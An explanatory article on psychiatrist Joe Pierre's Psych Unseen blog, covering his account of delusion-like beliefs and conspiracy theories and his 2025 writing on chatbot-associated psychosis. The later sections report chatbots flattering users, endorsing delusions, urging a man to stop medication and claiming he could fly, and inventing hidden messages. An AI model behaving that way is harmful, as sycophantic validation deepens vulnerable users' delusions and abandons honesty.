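# Psych Unseen: Joe Pierre's blog on false belief and its account of chatbots and delusion

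## Joe Pierre and his account of false belief before chatbots

The American psychiatrist Joe Pierre writes the blog Psych Unseen for *Psychology Today*, a magazine and website for general readers. Its subjects include delusions, conspiracy theories and misinformation, and in 2025 Pierre wrote there about reports of people who became delusional during long conversations with AI chatbots. By then he had been writing about false belief for more than two decades, first in religion and later in conspiracy theories and on the internet.

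Pierre is a professor of psychiatry at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). His UCSF Health profile, *Joseph (Joe) Pierre, MD*, lists him as chief of the inpatient unit at Langley Porter Psychiatric Hospital, where he treats adults hospitalized for psychosis, severe mood disorders and other mental illness. He studied at MIT, trained in medicine and psychiatry at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and worked there and in the city's Veterans Affairs hospitals before moving to San Francisco. His UCSF faculty profile, *Joseph Pierre, MD*, also lists clinical trials in schizophrenia and work as an expert witness in court cases where psychosis and ideology overlap.

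Pierre treats plainly ill people on the ward, but his blog is mostly about people who aren't. In *Delusion-Like Beliefs*, a guest post for a philosophy blog, Pierre (2020) called conspiracy theories a frequent topic of Psych Unseen and traced his interest back twenty years, to an attempt to separate religious belief from delusion. Thoughts on Record's *Dr. Joe Pierre*, a podcast page, describes the column more broadly as covering psychiatry, media and culture.

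### Delusions and their lookalikes

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, marked by delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thought. A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps despite contrary evidence. A hallucination is a perception with no outside source, such as hearing a voice when nobody is speaking. Mania is a period of abnormally high or irritable mood and energy, in which people sleep little, talk and think fast, and often form grand ideas about themselves. Severe mania can include psychosis.

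The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American handbook of diagnosis, excludes from its definition of delusion any belief that other members of a person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept. Pierre (2020), in *Forensic Psychiatry versus the Varieties of Delusion-Like Belief*, explained why this exclusion became so important. The German psychiatrist Karl Jaspers had described delusions as certain, resistant to argument and impossible in content. But some beliefs cannot be disproved, and psychiatrists often disagree about which ideas are impossible, so they came to rely on whether other people share a belief. For example, a man who expects the Messiah to return can easily find others who agree, but he would have much more difficulty if he believed that God had made him the Messiah.

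Pierre's work concerns the beliefs that this definition excludes. He uses "delusion-like belief" for a poorly supported belief, such as a conspiracy theory, that resembles a delusion but isn't a symptom of illness. Such beliefs are very common. About half the US population believes at least one conspiracy theory, according to a national survey that Pierre often cites. Other clinicians have adopted his term. A primer in Psychiatric Times (2024) applied it to conspiracy theories, cult beliefs and the doctrines of "sovereign citizens", who reject the government's authority.

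In practice, Pierre distinguishes delusions from conspiracy theories by where a belief came from and whom it is about. In *Conspiracy theory or delusion?* (2021), a short guide for psychiatrists, he wrote that delusions often grow out of strange inner experiences and usually centre on the person who holds them. By contrast, people pick up conspiracy theories from others, mostly online, and the theories explain events in the world. In *Delusions, Conspiracies, and False Beliefs* (2026), an interview with a psychiatry newsletter, Pierre described a young man he had admitted about ten years earlier for methamphetamine use. The man's main symptom seemed to be a belief in government conspiracies. When Pierre asked where it came from, the man sent him to Infowars, the website of the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones. Pierre found all of it there and concluded that his patient was repeating what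 he had read.

The distinction matters in court. *Delusions and conspiracy theories* (2025) reports that courts in the United States and Canada are likely to find a criminal defendant incompetent if symptoms prevent rational decisions, and will then typically order treatment. An error can therefore mean medicating someone for an opinion, or trying someone too ill to follow the case.

Tahir Rahman and other forensic psychiatrists proposed a new category, the "extreme overvalued belief", for beliefs that a subculture shares and that the holder defends with intense emotion and sometimes violence. They reported near-perfect agreement when evaluators sorted twelve written cases into delusions, obsessions and extreme overvalued beliefs. Pierre pointed out that the delusional patients in those cases also heard voices or had other psychotic symptoms, which gave the evaluators clues that a real case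 may not offer. Earlier studies of delusions had found an average agreement of 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, though results varied widely between studies. Pierre also thought the proposal served prosecutors, because it would mainly keep unusual beliefs out of an insanity defence.

### How a person holds a belief

Pierre's alternative is to treat delusion as a matter of degree. In the 2026 interview Pierre named four things he assesses:

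- conviction, or how sure the person is;
- preoccupation, or how much of the day the belief takes up;
- action, or what the person does because of it;
- emotional investment, or how strongly the person feels about it.

Pierre judges whether a belief is delusional less by its content than by how the person holds it. Many people say they believe in angels or aliens but rarely think about them, do nothing about them and admit some doubt when pressed. Pierre wouldn't call that delusional. Someone who is certain, can't stop thinking about the idea and feels driven to act on it is much closer to delusion.

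Pierre's list of dimensions has changed over the years. In *Integrating Non-Psychiatric Models of Delusion-Like Beliefs into Forensic Psychiatric Assessment* (2019), he used conviction, preoccupation and distress. In *Machinery of Misbelief* (2025), a review of Pierre's 2025 book, the psychiatrist Awais Aftab reports a version that also includes "extension", roughly how far the belief spreads through a person's life. Conviction and preoccupation appear in every version. Questionnaires that score such dimensions guide a clinician's judgement but do not replace it. Pierre recommends several, though in the interview he named no score at which a belief becomes a delusion.

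During the COVID-19 pandemic, the medical news site MDedge published a two-part article by Pierre and Ronald Pies, a professor of psychiatry at the State University of New York in Syracuse. The parts are titled *Believing in conspiracy theories is not delusional* and *Conspiracy theory belief, COVID-19, and medical intervention*. The second describes "Mr. A", a composite patient who is 70, retired, and has chronic lung disease. His doctor has advised him to get vaccinated, but he fears that the vaccine will change his DNA or give him COVID. Friends on social media have told him that its developers worked with the government to fake their results. He has no history of mental illness or drug use, and his mental state examination is normal. Pies and Pierre see no basis for calling him psychotic and no role for antipsychotic medication.

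They did not score Mr. A on the four measures, but the vignette has enough detail to try. His conviction looks fairly strong, since he dismisses the experts who call the vaccine safe. It is unclear whether he would admit any doubt. It would help to ask him whether the online source could have been wrong about DNA, a question Pies and Pierre suggest for patients with less fixed beliefs. Nothing suggests that he is preoccupied. He has acted on his beliefs by holding off on the injection, which is dangerous for a man with his lungs, though many healthy people did the same. He is afraid, but hardly more than other people who have heard the same rumours. That puts him well short of delusion, and the fact that he got his beliefs from friends is further evidence against it.

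Edgar Maddison Welch is a harder case. Welch believed "Pizzagate", the false story that Hillary Clinton and other Democrats ran a child sex-trafficking ring from a pizzeria in Washington. In December 2016 he drove 350 miles to the restaurant, fired three rifle shots into a locked closet door and surrendered to the police. He would score high on action and emotional investment, and he was convinced enough to make the trip. Pies and Pierre used him to show where the distinction is unclear, because he had made himself part of the story and taken on a personal mission. Yet under questioning Welch soon conceded that his information "wasn't 100%", which someone with a fixed belief would not do.

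When the newsletter's interviewer raised Welch as a challenge, Pierre answered that delusions are also self-referential. People with paranoid delusions think someone is after them and act to protect themselves, whereas Welch thought children were in danger and set out to save them. The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that content matters little, because whether a belief concerns the believer is a fact about its content. The four measures alone would have put Welch close to delusion, so the distinction in his case depends largely on content.

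People who believe in "gang stalking" think that governments or other powers watch and harass them personally, sometimes by beaming voices into their heads. Pierre wrote that these beliefs, taken individually, are textbook paranoid delusions. But the believers have found each other online and reject the diagnosis together, so a belief that ought to be unshareable now has a community. Pierre concedes that this makes a clear classification impossible. He advises clinicians to separate the widely shared idea of government surveillance from the patient's own claim to be a target, and to examine that claim closely.

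### *False* and the ordinary mind

Illness can't explain belief in a conspiracy theory if half the population believes it. Pierre wrote his book *False*, which Oxford University Press released in March 2025, to explain why normal people cling to false beliefs. In an essay about the book, also titled *False*, he recalled that he had wanted a single good source on the subject but had not found one.

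His answer is the "3M model" of mistrust, misinformation and motivated reasoning. (The publisher disliked the alliteration, so the book's subtitle has "disinformation", meaning falsehood spread on purpose, instead of "misinformation".) The process usually starts with mistrust, when people who doubt official sources, sometimes with good reason, look for others. On the internet they soon find misinformation, which appears beside reliable material and often attracts more attention. Motivated reasoning then leads them to accept claims that suit their existing views or their group and find fault with the rest. Education offers limited protection, since people with good critical skills are also good at dismissing unwelcome findings. In an interview with UCSF, Pierre gave the example of vaccines. Before the pandemic, confidence in them differed little between American political parties, but now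 people can tell fairly clearly from their party membership what they are expected to think.

The model grew out of an earlier paper, *Mistrust and Misinformation* (2020), in which Pierre attributed conspiracy belief to two components, mistrust of authoritative knowledge and biased handling of misinformation. He offered this explanation as an alternative to research that looked for a defect in the believer.

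Pierre calls the internet's effect "confirmation bias on steroids". Confirmation bias is the ordinary tendency to pick out information that supports what one already thinks. Pierre told UCSF that as a child in the 1970s he looked things up in a library or an encyclopaedia. Search engines and social media now select results based partly on a user's past behaviour, which reinforces the user's own tendency to choose agreeable information.

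The evidence for the software's role is weaker than the phrase suggests. In his 2019 article, Pierre acknowledged studies finding that people had overestimated how much "filter bubbles" and "echo chambers" cut users off from opposing views. He kept to the more modest claim that the internet exposes people to more misinformation and makes it easy to find others who share a fringe belief, and that both can strengthen conviction. This claim does not depend on algorithms hiding opposing views.

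Aftab highly recommended *False* and thought Pierre was at his best when he combined clinical experience with cognitive science. He had two reservations, both drawing partly on the work of the philosopher Dan Williams. The first concerned the definition of misinformation as information that is wrong or false. Aftab noted that much of today's science will turn out to be wrong, but nobody would call all of it misinformation. He did not consider this a fatal flaw, because Pierre keeps to clear examples such as Pizzagate and microchips in vaccines. The definition is less helpful where experts disagree. The second reservation was that Pierre takes a "post-truth" world for granted, whereas Williams denies that there was ever a golden age of objectivity. Williams also thinks outright fabrications reach only a small part of society. Aftab contrasted this with Pierre's view that such falsehoods have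 already helped to decide elections and caused deaths, though Pierre wrote the book before Williams's critiques became widely known.

In *False*, Pierre proposes remedies ranging from school lessons in media literacy to more content moderation by platforms. For individuals, he recommends intellectual humility, cognitive flexibility (a willingness to change one's mind) and analytical thinking. Aftab observed that even the social reforms mostly aim, in the end, to make individuals more careful thinkers.

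### Advice for the families of QAnon believers

Pierre had already given practical advice on the blog about helping people leave QAnon, the conspiracy theory that Satanic paedophiles secretly run the world and that Donald Trump is fighting them. Its followers decode cryptic online posts from an anonymous figure called Q. Commonwealth Club's *False Beliefs in a Post-Truth World*, the page for a talk Pierre gave on his book, lists a Psych Unseen post from September 2020 titled "4 Keys to Help Someone Climb Out of the QAnon Rabbit Hole". The news site Heavy (2020) interviewed him that month about his three-part QAnon series.

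Pierre told Heavy that QAnon belief is not a mental illness. He compared it to a cult and to a role-playing game, with an element of addiction in the endless decoding. How far it becomes a clinical problem depends again on preoccupation, measured by how much time a person gives it. He separated "fence-sitters", who are still looking for answers and may respond to facts, from "true believers", who usually won't. For a true believer, the theory has become an identity and a source of company. The two sides also no longer agree on what counts as evidence, so debate turns into a fight over who is right.

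Pierre advised families to stay in touch, say that they are worried, talk about other things where they can, and listen when QAnon comes up. He also suggested motivational interviewing, a method from addiction treatment in which the helper avoids confrontation and asks questions that let people judge for themselves how a habit is harming them. Ridicule might change the mind of someone undecided but would have no effect on a true believer. Pierre told Heavy that he had not treated any QAnon believers. His advice is an informed extrapolation from work on cults and addiction, and no trial supports it.

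Five years later, Pierre told UCSF that people who want to show a difficult uncle how wrong he is are unlikely to succeed, and that he generally avoids such arguments at Thanksgiving dinner. With patients and with friends he disagrees with, he asks the person to say more about the belief and then where it came from. A patient's answer also helps him tell a conspiracy theory from a delusion.

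## The 2025 posts on chatbots and delusion

In August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that AI chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. Talking to a chatbot feels like talking to a person, although the user knows it is a machine. According to *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025), Østergaard thought this contradiction could set off psychosis in someone already vulnerable, especially if the chatbot also confirmed far-fetched ideas. There were no verified cases at the time, so Østergaard imagined some. In one, a user believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot. In another, a user thinks that he and ChatGPT have worked out a plan to save the planet. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard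 described the idea as a gut feeling that came from trying the chatbots himself.

Press reports in spring 2025 seemed to support his view. In May, *Rolling Stone* wrote about a teacher whose long-term partner had come to see ChatGPT as a divine mentor. Its messages gave him titles such as "river walker" and urged him to outgrow his human relationships. In June, the *New York Times* reported on Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who had asked ChatGPT about the theory that reality is a computer simulation. The replies described him as a soul planted in a false world to wake others, encouraged him to give up his medication and assured him that he could fly if he fully believed it. Torres spent up to 16 hours a day talking to ChatGPT before he stepped back. Futurism published *People Are Being Involuntarily Committed, Jailed After Spiraling Into "ChatGPT Psychosis"* (2025) the same month.

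Critics were also complaining that an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, had made it too eager to flatter. Østergaard (2025) returned to his hypothesis that summer in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* and put more weight on this sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. By then, users and their relatives had been writing to him about similar episodes. He told Aarhus University that he was "quite certain" of a causal link, but that his opinion was of little interest until someone tested the link.

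Pierre began writing about chatbots and delusion on Psych Unseen in early July 2025 with "Can AI Chatbots Worsen Psychosis and Cause Delusions?" He followed it that month with "Deification as a Risk Factor for AI-Associated Psychosis", and also wrote "Why Is AI-Associated Psychosis Happening and Who's at Risk?" The account of his argument below draws on what he published or said elsewhere, not on the text of the posts. He set out the same ideas in interviews, an August 2025 thread on X, an October opinion piece in the BMJ (*Can AI chatbots validate delusional thinking?*, 2025), and a case report with Gaeta and other UCSF colleagues (*You're Not Crazy*, 2025).

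### Associated, exacerbated and induced

The title of the first post raises two questions: whether chatbots worsen existing psychosis, and whether they cause delusions in people who were well. Pierre uses three terms to distinguish these cases. "AI-associated psychosis" covers any psychotic symptoms that appear in the context of chatbot use, whatever the cause. "AI-exacerbated psychosis" is existing psychosis or mental illness that chatbot use worsens. "AI-induced psychosis" is psychosis that chatbot use causes in a person with no significant psychiatric history.

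In PBS's *What to know about ‘AI psychosis’ and the effect of AI chatbots*, Pierre said there was evidence that chatbots can both worsen existing psychosis and induce new psychosis, but that worsening was probably much more common. He had seen a handful of cases in hospital, some in patients with long-standing mental illness and a few in patients with no substantial mental health problems before. The reported symptoms were nearly all delusional thinking, with little sign of hallucinations.

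Suppose a man with schizophrenia has been stable for years, starts talking to a chatbot every night, and within weeks believes it is sending him orders. Under the definitions, his old records and his family's account would place him in the exacerbated group, provided he hadn't stopped his medication first. A clinician would need more evidence to place someone in the induced group, including a careful history that finds no earlier illness and dated chat logs showing that the long conversations came before the first strange belief. The clinician would also have to rule out other recent causes, such as stimulants or several nights without sleep. If nobody can establish the order of events, the evidence supports only the term "associated."

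It is very hard to show that someone had no prior vulnerability. Pierre and colleagues list factors that a journalist could easily miss, including undiagnosed mood disorders, recent trauma, a family history of psychosis, cannabis and caffeine use, belief in the paranormal and a willingness to suspend disbelief. Nearly everyone has at least one of these. If any one of them ruled out induction, there would be almost no induced cases, so the number depends heavily on how much of a person's history a clinician treats as significant.

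This also explains an apparent disagreement between Pierre and one of his co-authors, the UCSF psychiatry resident Karthik Sarma. In *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, an autumn 2026 interview in UCSF Magazine, Sarma thought it unlikely that a chatbot would trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, though he said nobody knew for sure. Pierre was talking about people with no significant *history*. Both could be right, because a person can be vulnerable for years without becoming ill.

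Other researchers have made a similar distinction. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, use a typology by Flathers and colleagues in which a chatbot may be a "catalyst" for new symptoms or an "amplifier" of old ones. The other two roles are "coauthor" of harmful narratives and merely the "object" of a delusion, as radios and televisions have been for other patients.

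### How a chatbot could harden a belief

Pierre begins by explaining how chatbots work. A large language model, the system underneath a chatbot, learns patterns from vast amounts of text and uses them to predict likely next words. Further training makes it good at conversation. Its replies sound plausible and mirror the user's subject and style, but nothing in the process guarantees that they are true.

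Chatbots also tend to agree with the user. Østergaard attributes this to training on user feedback, because people reward answers that please them. Pierre and colleagues attribute it to a design meant to keep users engaged. Both explanations could be true, but the second gives companies a commercial reason not to fix the problem. Pierre told PBS that OpenAI had tried to release a less agreeable version but customers had objected.

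Next, a vulnerable user brings up a slightly odd idea. The chatbot supports it, the user returns with a bolder version, and the chatbot supports that too. Augustin and colleagues describe a user who asked ChatGPT to check a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages. ChatGPT agreed "100%" that the receipt needed analysis, then produced supposed references to the man's mother, his former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol.

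Pierre uses "immersion" for chatbot use that crowds out sleep and human company. As use increases, the user sees less of people who might object to an idea, and loses sleep, which is itself a risk factor for psychosis. A user who also believes the chatbot is a superior intelligence has a reason to discount any objections they still hear. The user becomes more certain of the idea and spends more of the day on it, which moves it closer to delusion on two of the measures Pierre had used for years.

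Pierre and colleagues apply his old phrase "confirmation bias on steroids" to this process. It fits chatbots better than it fitted search engines. Someone searching the web for support has to find another person who already holds the belief, and people who believe they have a secret destiny will usually find nobody who shares that belief. A chatbot can produce support for a belief that nobody else holds. This also undermines Pierre's earlier distinction between conspiracy theories and delusions. Torres's belief came partly from outside him, like a conspiracy theory, but it was about himself, like a delusion.

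Several kinds of evidence support parts of this account. Augustin and colleagues summarise a study by Moore and colleagues of 391,562 messages from 19 users' delusional exchanges with chatbots. More than 70% of the chatbot messages were sycophantic. Conversations tended to continue after messages that endorsed a user's delusion or expressed romantic interest. The mechanism predicts this, but a study of 19 people who had delusional conversations can't show how often chatbots respond to ordinary users in the same way, or whether the endorsement made anyone ill.

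*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) compares the process to the rare condition in which two people come to share a delusion. Their simulation produced a feedback loop between a sycophantic chatbot and a paranoid user. This shows that the loop is possible under their assumptions, but finding out whether it happens in patients would take other methods.

In a simpler test, Østergaard opened a free ChatGPT account and pretended to be at least mildly manic (*Chatbots and delusions*, 2025). The replies praised his energy, followed his jumping thoughts and helped him pitch a cryptocurrency whose value would track the planets. When he dropped the act and asked whether it could see the problem, ChatGPT listed the risks accurately. The model evidently had this information all along, but it had not shaped the earlier replies. Østergaard admitted that this was a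 single conversation and that he may have led the chatbot on.

### Deification and the ELIZA effect

People have treated computers as human since the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum created ELIZA, a simple program that could hold a typed conversation. The "ELIZA effect" is the tendency to see a person behind the text and perhaps grow attached to it. It is a form of what psychologists call anthropomorphism, the habit of giving human qualities to things.

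Pierre uses "deification" to mean treating a chatbot as a superhuman intelligence or godlike authority. Someone who treats a chatbot as an oracle has little reason to check what it produces, but someone who loves it as a friend may still argue with it, because people know that friends make mistakes. The *Rolling Stone* cases include both attitudes, since some spouses thought the chatbot was alive and the teacher's partner thought it was divine.

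Pierre and colleagues cite three experimental or survey findings in support. Users overestimate how accurate language models are. Their trust in a model depends on how intelligent they think it is, not on how human it seems. People who know less about AI are more inclined to use it, and more likely to "perceive AI as magical and experience feelings of awe". The second finding helps Pierre most because it separates seeing a model as intelligent from seeing it as human, and links trust to the first, which is the attitude he worries about. But all three findings concern trust or interest in AI. None of the studies followed people to see who became psychotic, so in the case report Pierre and colleagues say only that deification "might be" a risk factor.

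Pierre's comparisons are meant to lower the standing of chatbots. In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, López González reports that Pierre noted in his BMJ piece that critics had likened chatbots to a Ouija board or a "psychic's con". In both, people supply much of the meaning themselves and credit it to a higher source.

### Cause or early symptom

Pierre called the link with hours of use "a kind of dose effect". In medicine, a dose effect is good evidence of causation when people who take more of something fall ill at a higher rate. But Pierre's evidence came from his own inpatients and people described in the press, all of whom had already become ill. To establish a dose effect, researchers would need to know how many people use chatbots just as heavily and stay well. Pierre thought the problem was rare, given the enormous number of users.

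Sarma also objects that heavy chatbot use may be an early sign that an episode has begun, rather than its cause. One of his patients takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, and nobody thinks the showers cause the mania. His explanation is plausible for mania in particular, because a chatbot will answer at four in the morning, when other people are asleep.

The objection doesn't rule out harm. Østergaard proposes that chatbots could feed mania by boosting an elated mood, keeping pace with racing thoughts, encouraging hypersexuality and keeping the user awake. An episode might lead a person to talk to a chatbot all night, and the lost sleep might then make the episode worse. OpenAI has acknowledged, in a statement quoted by PBS, that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Long conversations may therefore expose a person to worse replies as well as more of them. Researchers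 might be able to separate these possibilities by comparing dated chat logs with independent evidence of when sleep, mood and behaviour began to change.

The same problem is worse for deification. If a man believes that ChatGPT is a god who has chosen him, that belief may be his delusion. Counting it as a risk factor would then mean explaining the illness by one of its symptoms. The milder attitude, that a chatbot is almost always right, is easier to study because many healthy people hold it. Sarma's group is developing a questionnaire with questions about, among other things, how often people believe AI over a human expert and whether they prefer a chatbot's company to that of family or friends. Those questions come close to measuring deification and immersion. If researchers gave them to healthy people and followed those people for long enough, they could learn whether deification and immersion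 came before delusion or after it.

Sycophancy is less open to this objection, since it is a trait of the chatbot and exists before any particular user falls ill. Users do influence it, as Østergaard found when he played his part, but researchers can vary it deliberately, so of Pierre's three suspected factors it is the one an experiment could test most directly. Østergaard has called for such controlled experiments, alongside clinical case reports and interviews with patients.

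Pierre and colleagues also take seriously the idea that chatbots have changed only the subject matter of delusions. Earlier patients believed that radios, televisions or satellites were controlling them, and new technology has regularly appeared in delusions without causing them. They answer that a chatbot, unlike a television, replies. In the logs they reviewed, the chatbot had helped to form the patient's beliefs. That is good evidence that it affected what she came to believe, but weaker evidence that she would have stayed well without it.

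### Advice to users and families

Pierre advises anyone whose chatbot use has become a problem to stop, learn how chatbots work, and hear from people who have recovered from similar experiences. When psychosis is evident, the person needs psychiatric care. He advises relatives, as he did when writing about QAnon, to stay in touch, listen, and not try to win the argument.

Stopping chatbot use is the best supported of these steps, though no trial has tested it. It has few downsides and gives the person a chance to sleep and see other people, which would be sensible whether the chatbot use was a cause or a symptom. It is hard to persuade someone to stop when they believe the chatbot is the only one who understands them. People who have been through the same thing may have more influence than a doctor, since they can describe how convincing it felt and how it ended.

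The case for AI literacy (an understanding of how chatbots work and where they fail) rests mainly on the finding that people who know less about AI are more drawn to it. Jutla (2026), in *AI Literacy Is a Deflection of Responsibility*, objects that companies promote chatbots as brilliant and give them an interface that people find persuasive even when they know better. Ms. A, the patient in Pierre's own case report, understood language models well, so knowledge is not sufficient protection, though it may still help others. Pierre told PBS that makers and consumers share responsibility, and he suggested safer products and warnings about inappropriate use.

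The QAnon advice needs the most care when applied to delusions involving chatbots. Pierre devised it for families of people who, in his view, were not mentally ill, and patience was reasonable because there was nothing to treat. A relative who has stopped sleeping and thinks a chatbot is sending secret messages may need to go to a hospital that week. Listening without ridicule is still a good way to keep that person talking, and it may make them more willing to accept help, but a family shouldn't wait for gentle questions to work. Sarma suggests that doctors ask about chatbot use and that patients tell their doctors what they talk about with AI, which is simpler and could happen much earlier.

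## How the press used Pierre's account

Futurism, a technology news site, quoted Pierre on 28 June 2025 in an article on people who had ended up in psychiatric hospitals or jail after becoming fixated on a chatbot. His first blog post on the subject followed within days.

Two of the article's cases were men with no known history of mental illness. One had gone to ChatGPT about twelve weeks earlier for help with a gardening and construction project. The conversations turned to philosophy, and he came to believe that he had created a sentient AI and "broken" mathematics and physics with it. He stopped sleeping, lost weight and lost his job. His wife and a friend went out to buy petrol for the drive to the hospital and returned to find him with a rope around his neck. The other man, in his early forties, wanted help with administrative tasks in a stressful new job. Within ten days he believed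 the world was under threat and he had to save it. He remembers trying to speak to a police officer "backwards through time" before he had a moment of clarity and agreed to go to hospital.

Pierre told Futurism that he had seen similar cases in his own practice. After reviewing details of the reported cases and some of the conversations with ChatGPT, he agreed that these people appeared to have a form of delusional psychosis, even those with no history of serious mental illness. He called the term accurate and wanted to "specifically emphasize the delusional part". He was judging their symptoms, and nothing he said in the article blamed ChatGPT for causing them. But the headline contained the phrase "ChatGPT psychosis", and a reader could easily think he had endorsed it. Slashdot's *People Are Being Committed After Spiraling Into 'ChatGPT Psychosis'*, a summary of the article for a technology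 forum, mentioned only "a San Francisco psychiatrist" who had seen similar cases, leaving out the chats he had read and his emphasis on delusions.

Pierre also told Futurism that people trust chatbots in a way they probably wouldn't trust a human, because of a "mythology" that the machines are reliable. On his blog in July, he called this attitude deification, and the press soon picked up the word. NewsNation used it in the headline *People risking ‘deification’ using ChatGPT for emotional support*. Many people seek comfort from a chatbot without thinking it superhuman, so the headline applied his warning to many more users than he had in mind.

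In an August explainer for *TIME*, *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis*, Hart (2025) cited Pierre only for his advice to companies. Pierre wanted them to study which users are harmed and how, and then design protections to match, such as redirecting troubling conversations or adding a kind of warning label.

The *New York Post* published *Bots like ChatGPT are triggering ‘AI psychosis’* (2025) two days later and did not quote Pierre. The headline added "even with no history of mental illness". The newspaper's main source, Tess Quesenberry, a physician assistant at a Californian detox clinic, said that this could happen. But she also described the phenomenon as a "new way for existing vulnerabilities to manifest" and thought that people with a personal or family history of psychosis were at the highest risk. Pierre's view was close to hers, but the headline left out the role of existing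 vulnerabilities.

The same cases also kept recurring, so a reader could have counted one person several times. The *Post* described a 30-year-old autistic man who became convinced he could bend time and was hospitalized twice. He is apparently the man NewsNation discussed with Pierre, crediting the *Wall Street Journal*. In December, Futurism again brought up a man who believed he could bend time.

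### The PBS interview

John Yang interviewed Pierre for PBS on 31 August 2025, days after the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over their son's suicide. Yang introduced the subject as delusional beliefs "triggered by" chatbots. Pierre answered with the terms from his blog and said worsening was probably much more common than induction.

Yang then asked how often people with no earlier problems were affected. Pierre thought it was "actually fairly rare", because so many people use chatbots and the media had reported only a small handful of cases, although clinicians were starting to notice more. Media reports are a poor way to count patients, but his conclusion could still be right even if reporters missed most cases. By December the *Wall Street Journal* knew of dozens of potential cases, when ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. If there were fifty such cases and reporters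 had found only one in a thousand, the true total would be 50,000, or about one user in 16,000. That would still be rare, though it would mean a great many patients.

Pierre used "dose effect" to describe what he saw in people who spent hours on end with a chatbot, often without company, sleep or even food. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter article *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* repeated this point and his other main qualifications, that cases are rare and more likely in people who already have mental health problems. It added that very few people had been affected "as far as anyone knows", a sensible caution given the missing data.

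Pierre said that makers and users share responsibility, as they do for any consumer product. *AI Literacy Is a Deflection of Responsibility* later attacked the emphasis on users. Pierre had been tougher on companies in June, when he told Futurism that there should be liability for things that cause harm and "the rules get made because someone gets hurt". His two positions are compatible, since a company can be liable for a dangerous product even if some customers use it unwisely.

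He also mentioned that customers had resisted a less agreeable ChatGPT. Dupré's *Research Psychiatrist Warns He's Seeing a Wave of AI Psychosis* reports that when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, users found it colder and pleaded for the old model, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within a day. This makes it harder to blame the company alone. It also suggests that consumer choice won't fix the problem, because many people want the same quality that puts a few at risk. If so, the case for the liability Pierre had mentioned in June is stronger.

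### "Induced" and "associated"

Pierre's case report on Ms. A drew more coverage in December. MedPage Today kept his qualifications. He said there that psychosis can arise "in the setting of chatbot use" in people who have never had it before, and he listed other risk factors, such as lost sleep and stimulants. He said one of the biggest remaining mysteries is how many people are affected without any of those risk factors. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* asked an outside psychiatrist, who doubted that the chatbot was the sole cause. The headline of PsyPost's *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion* called the delusion "fueled by a sycophantic AI", which is stronger than anything Pierre and his co-authors concluded.

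On 27 December, *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* (Schechner and Jargon, 2025) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that leading psychiatrists increasingly agreed that chatbots "might be linked" to psychosis. Over nine months, these doctors had seen, or reviewed the files of, dozens of patients who became ill after long, delusion-filled conversations. Keith Sakata, another UCSF psychiatrist, had treated fifteen. The reporters used the term "AI-induced psychosis" but noted that it had no formal definition and that psychiatrists cautioned against calling chatbots the cause.

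Press reports quoted Pierre as saying that doctors must ask why someone would "just happen to coincidentally enter a psychotic state" while using a chatbot. The question is worth asking about a patient, but coincidence is a more plausible explanation than he suggests. Among 800 million people, some will become psychotic in any given week whatever they are doing. Others may be using a chatbot all night because they are already becoming ill, as his co-author Karthik Sarma has argued.

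Futurism's *Doctors Say AI Use Is Almost Certainly Linked to Developing Psychosis* (2025) rewrote the *Journal*'s report. It changed "might be linked" to "almost certainly linked" and described doctors as "close" to establishing the connection rather than "closer". Futurism kept the warning about cause but was less careful with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users, about 560,000 people, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The article described these users as showing signs of "AI psychosis", but OpenAI's figure would include a man who has had schizophrenia for twenty years and mentions his delusions to ChatGPT.

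CNN's Sara Sidner interviewed Pierre about the *Journal*'s report three days after it appeared. According to the transcript, *Dr. Joe Pierre is Interviewed about A.I. Chatbots Linked to Psychosis* (2025), she first read out the newspaper's statement that patients had symptoms "following" long conversations, then asked how "A.I. induced psychosis" begins. Pierre replied that he preferred to say "associated", because the chatbot's part in causing the psychosis was still unclear.

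"Induced" means that the person had no significant psychiatric history and that, without the chatbot, they would not have become psychotic when they did. A doctor who writes "associated" makes neither claim, so the note would still be accurate if a woman's all-night conversations with ChatGPT turned out to have been the first sign of a manic episode.

Pierre sounded more cautious here than he had on PBS, where he said there was evidence that chatbots were creating psychosis in some people. He could hold both views, since chatbots may have induced psychosis in a few cases while the cause of most remains unclear. But he did not explain in either interview what evidence would justify saying that chatbots create psychosis, and viewers of the two could have come away with different impressions.

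Pierre added on CNN that these long conversations sometimes turn to esoteric subjects, and he cited a *Washington Post* finding that about 13 percent of users go to chatbots for musing and abstract discussion. If that is right, philosophical conversation is too common to be a warning sign in itself. This is presumably why his advice was about hours of use and misplaced trust.

### Objections to the label

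Pierre's complaint about "induced" also applies to the popular term "AI psychosis". Sarma told UCSF Magazine that he disliked the term because it implies that AI causes the psychosis directly. The psychiatrist and neuroscientist Michael Halassa admired the investigative reporting but was uncomfortable with headlines about chatbots "causing" psychosis or "preying" on vulnerable minds. He suggested "cognitive pattern amplification" as an alternative in *AI Psychosis?*.

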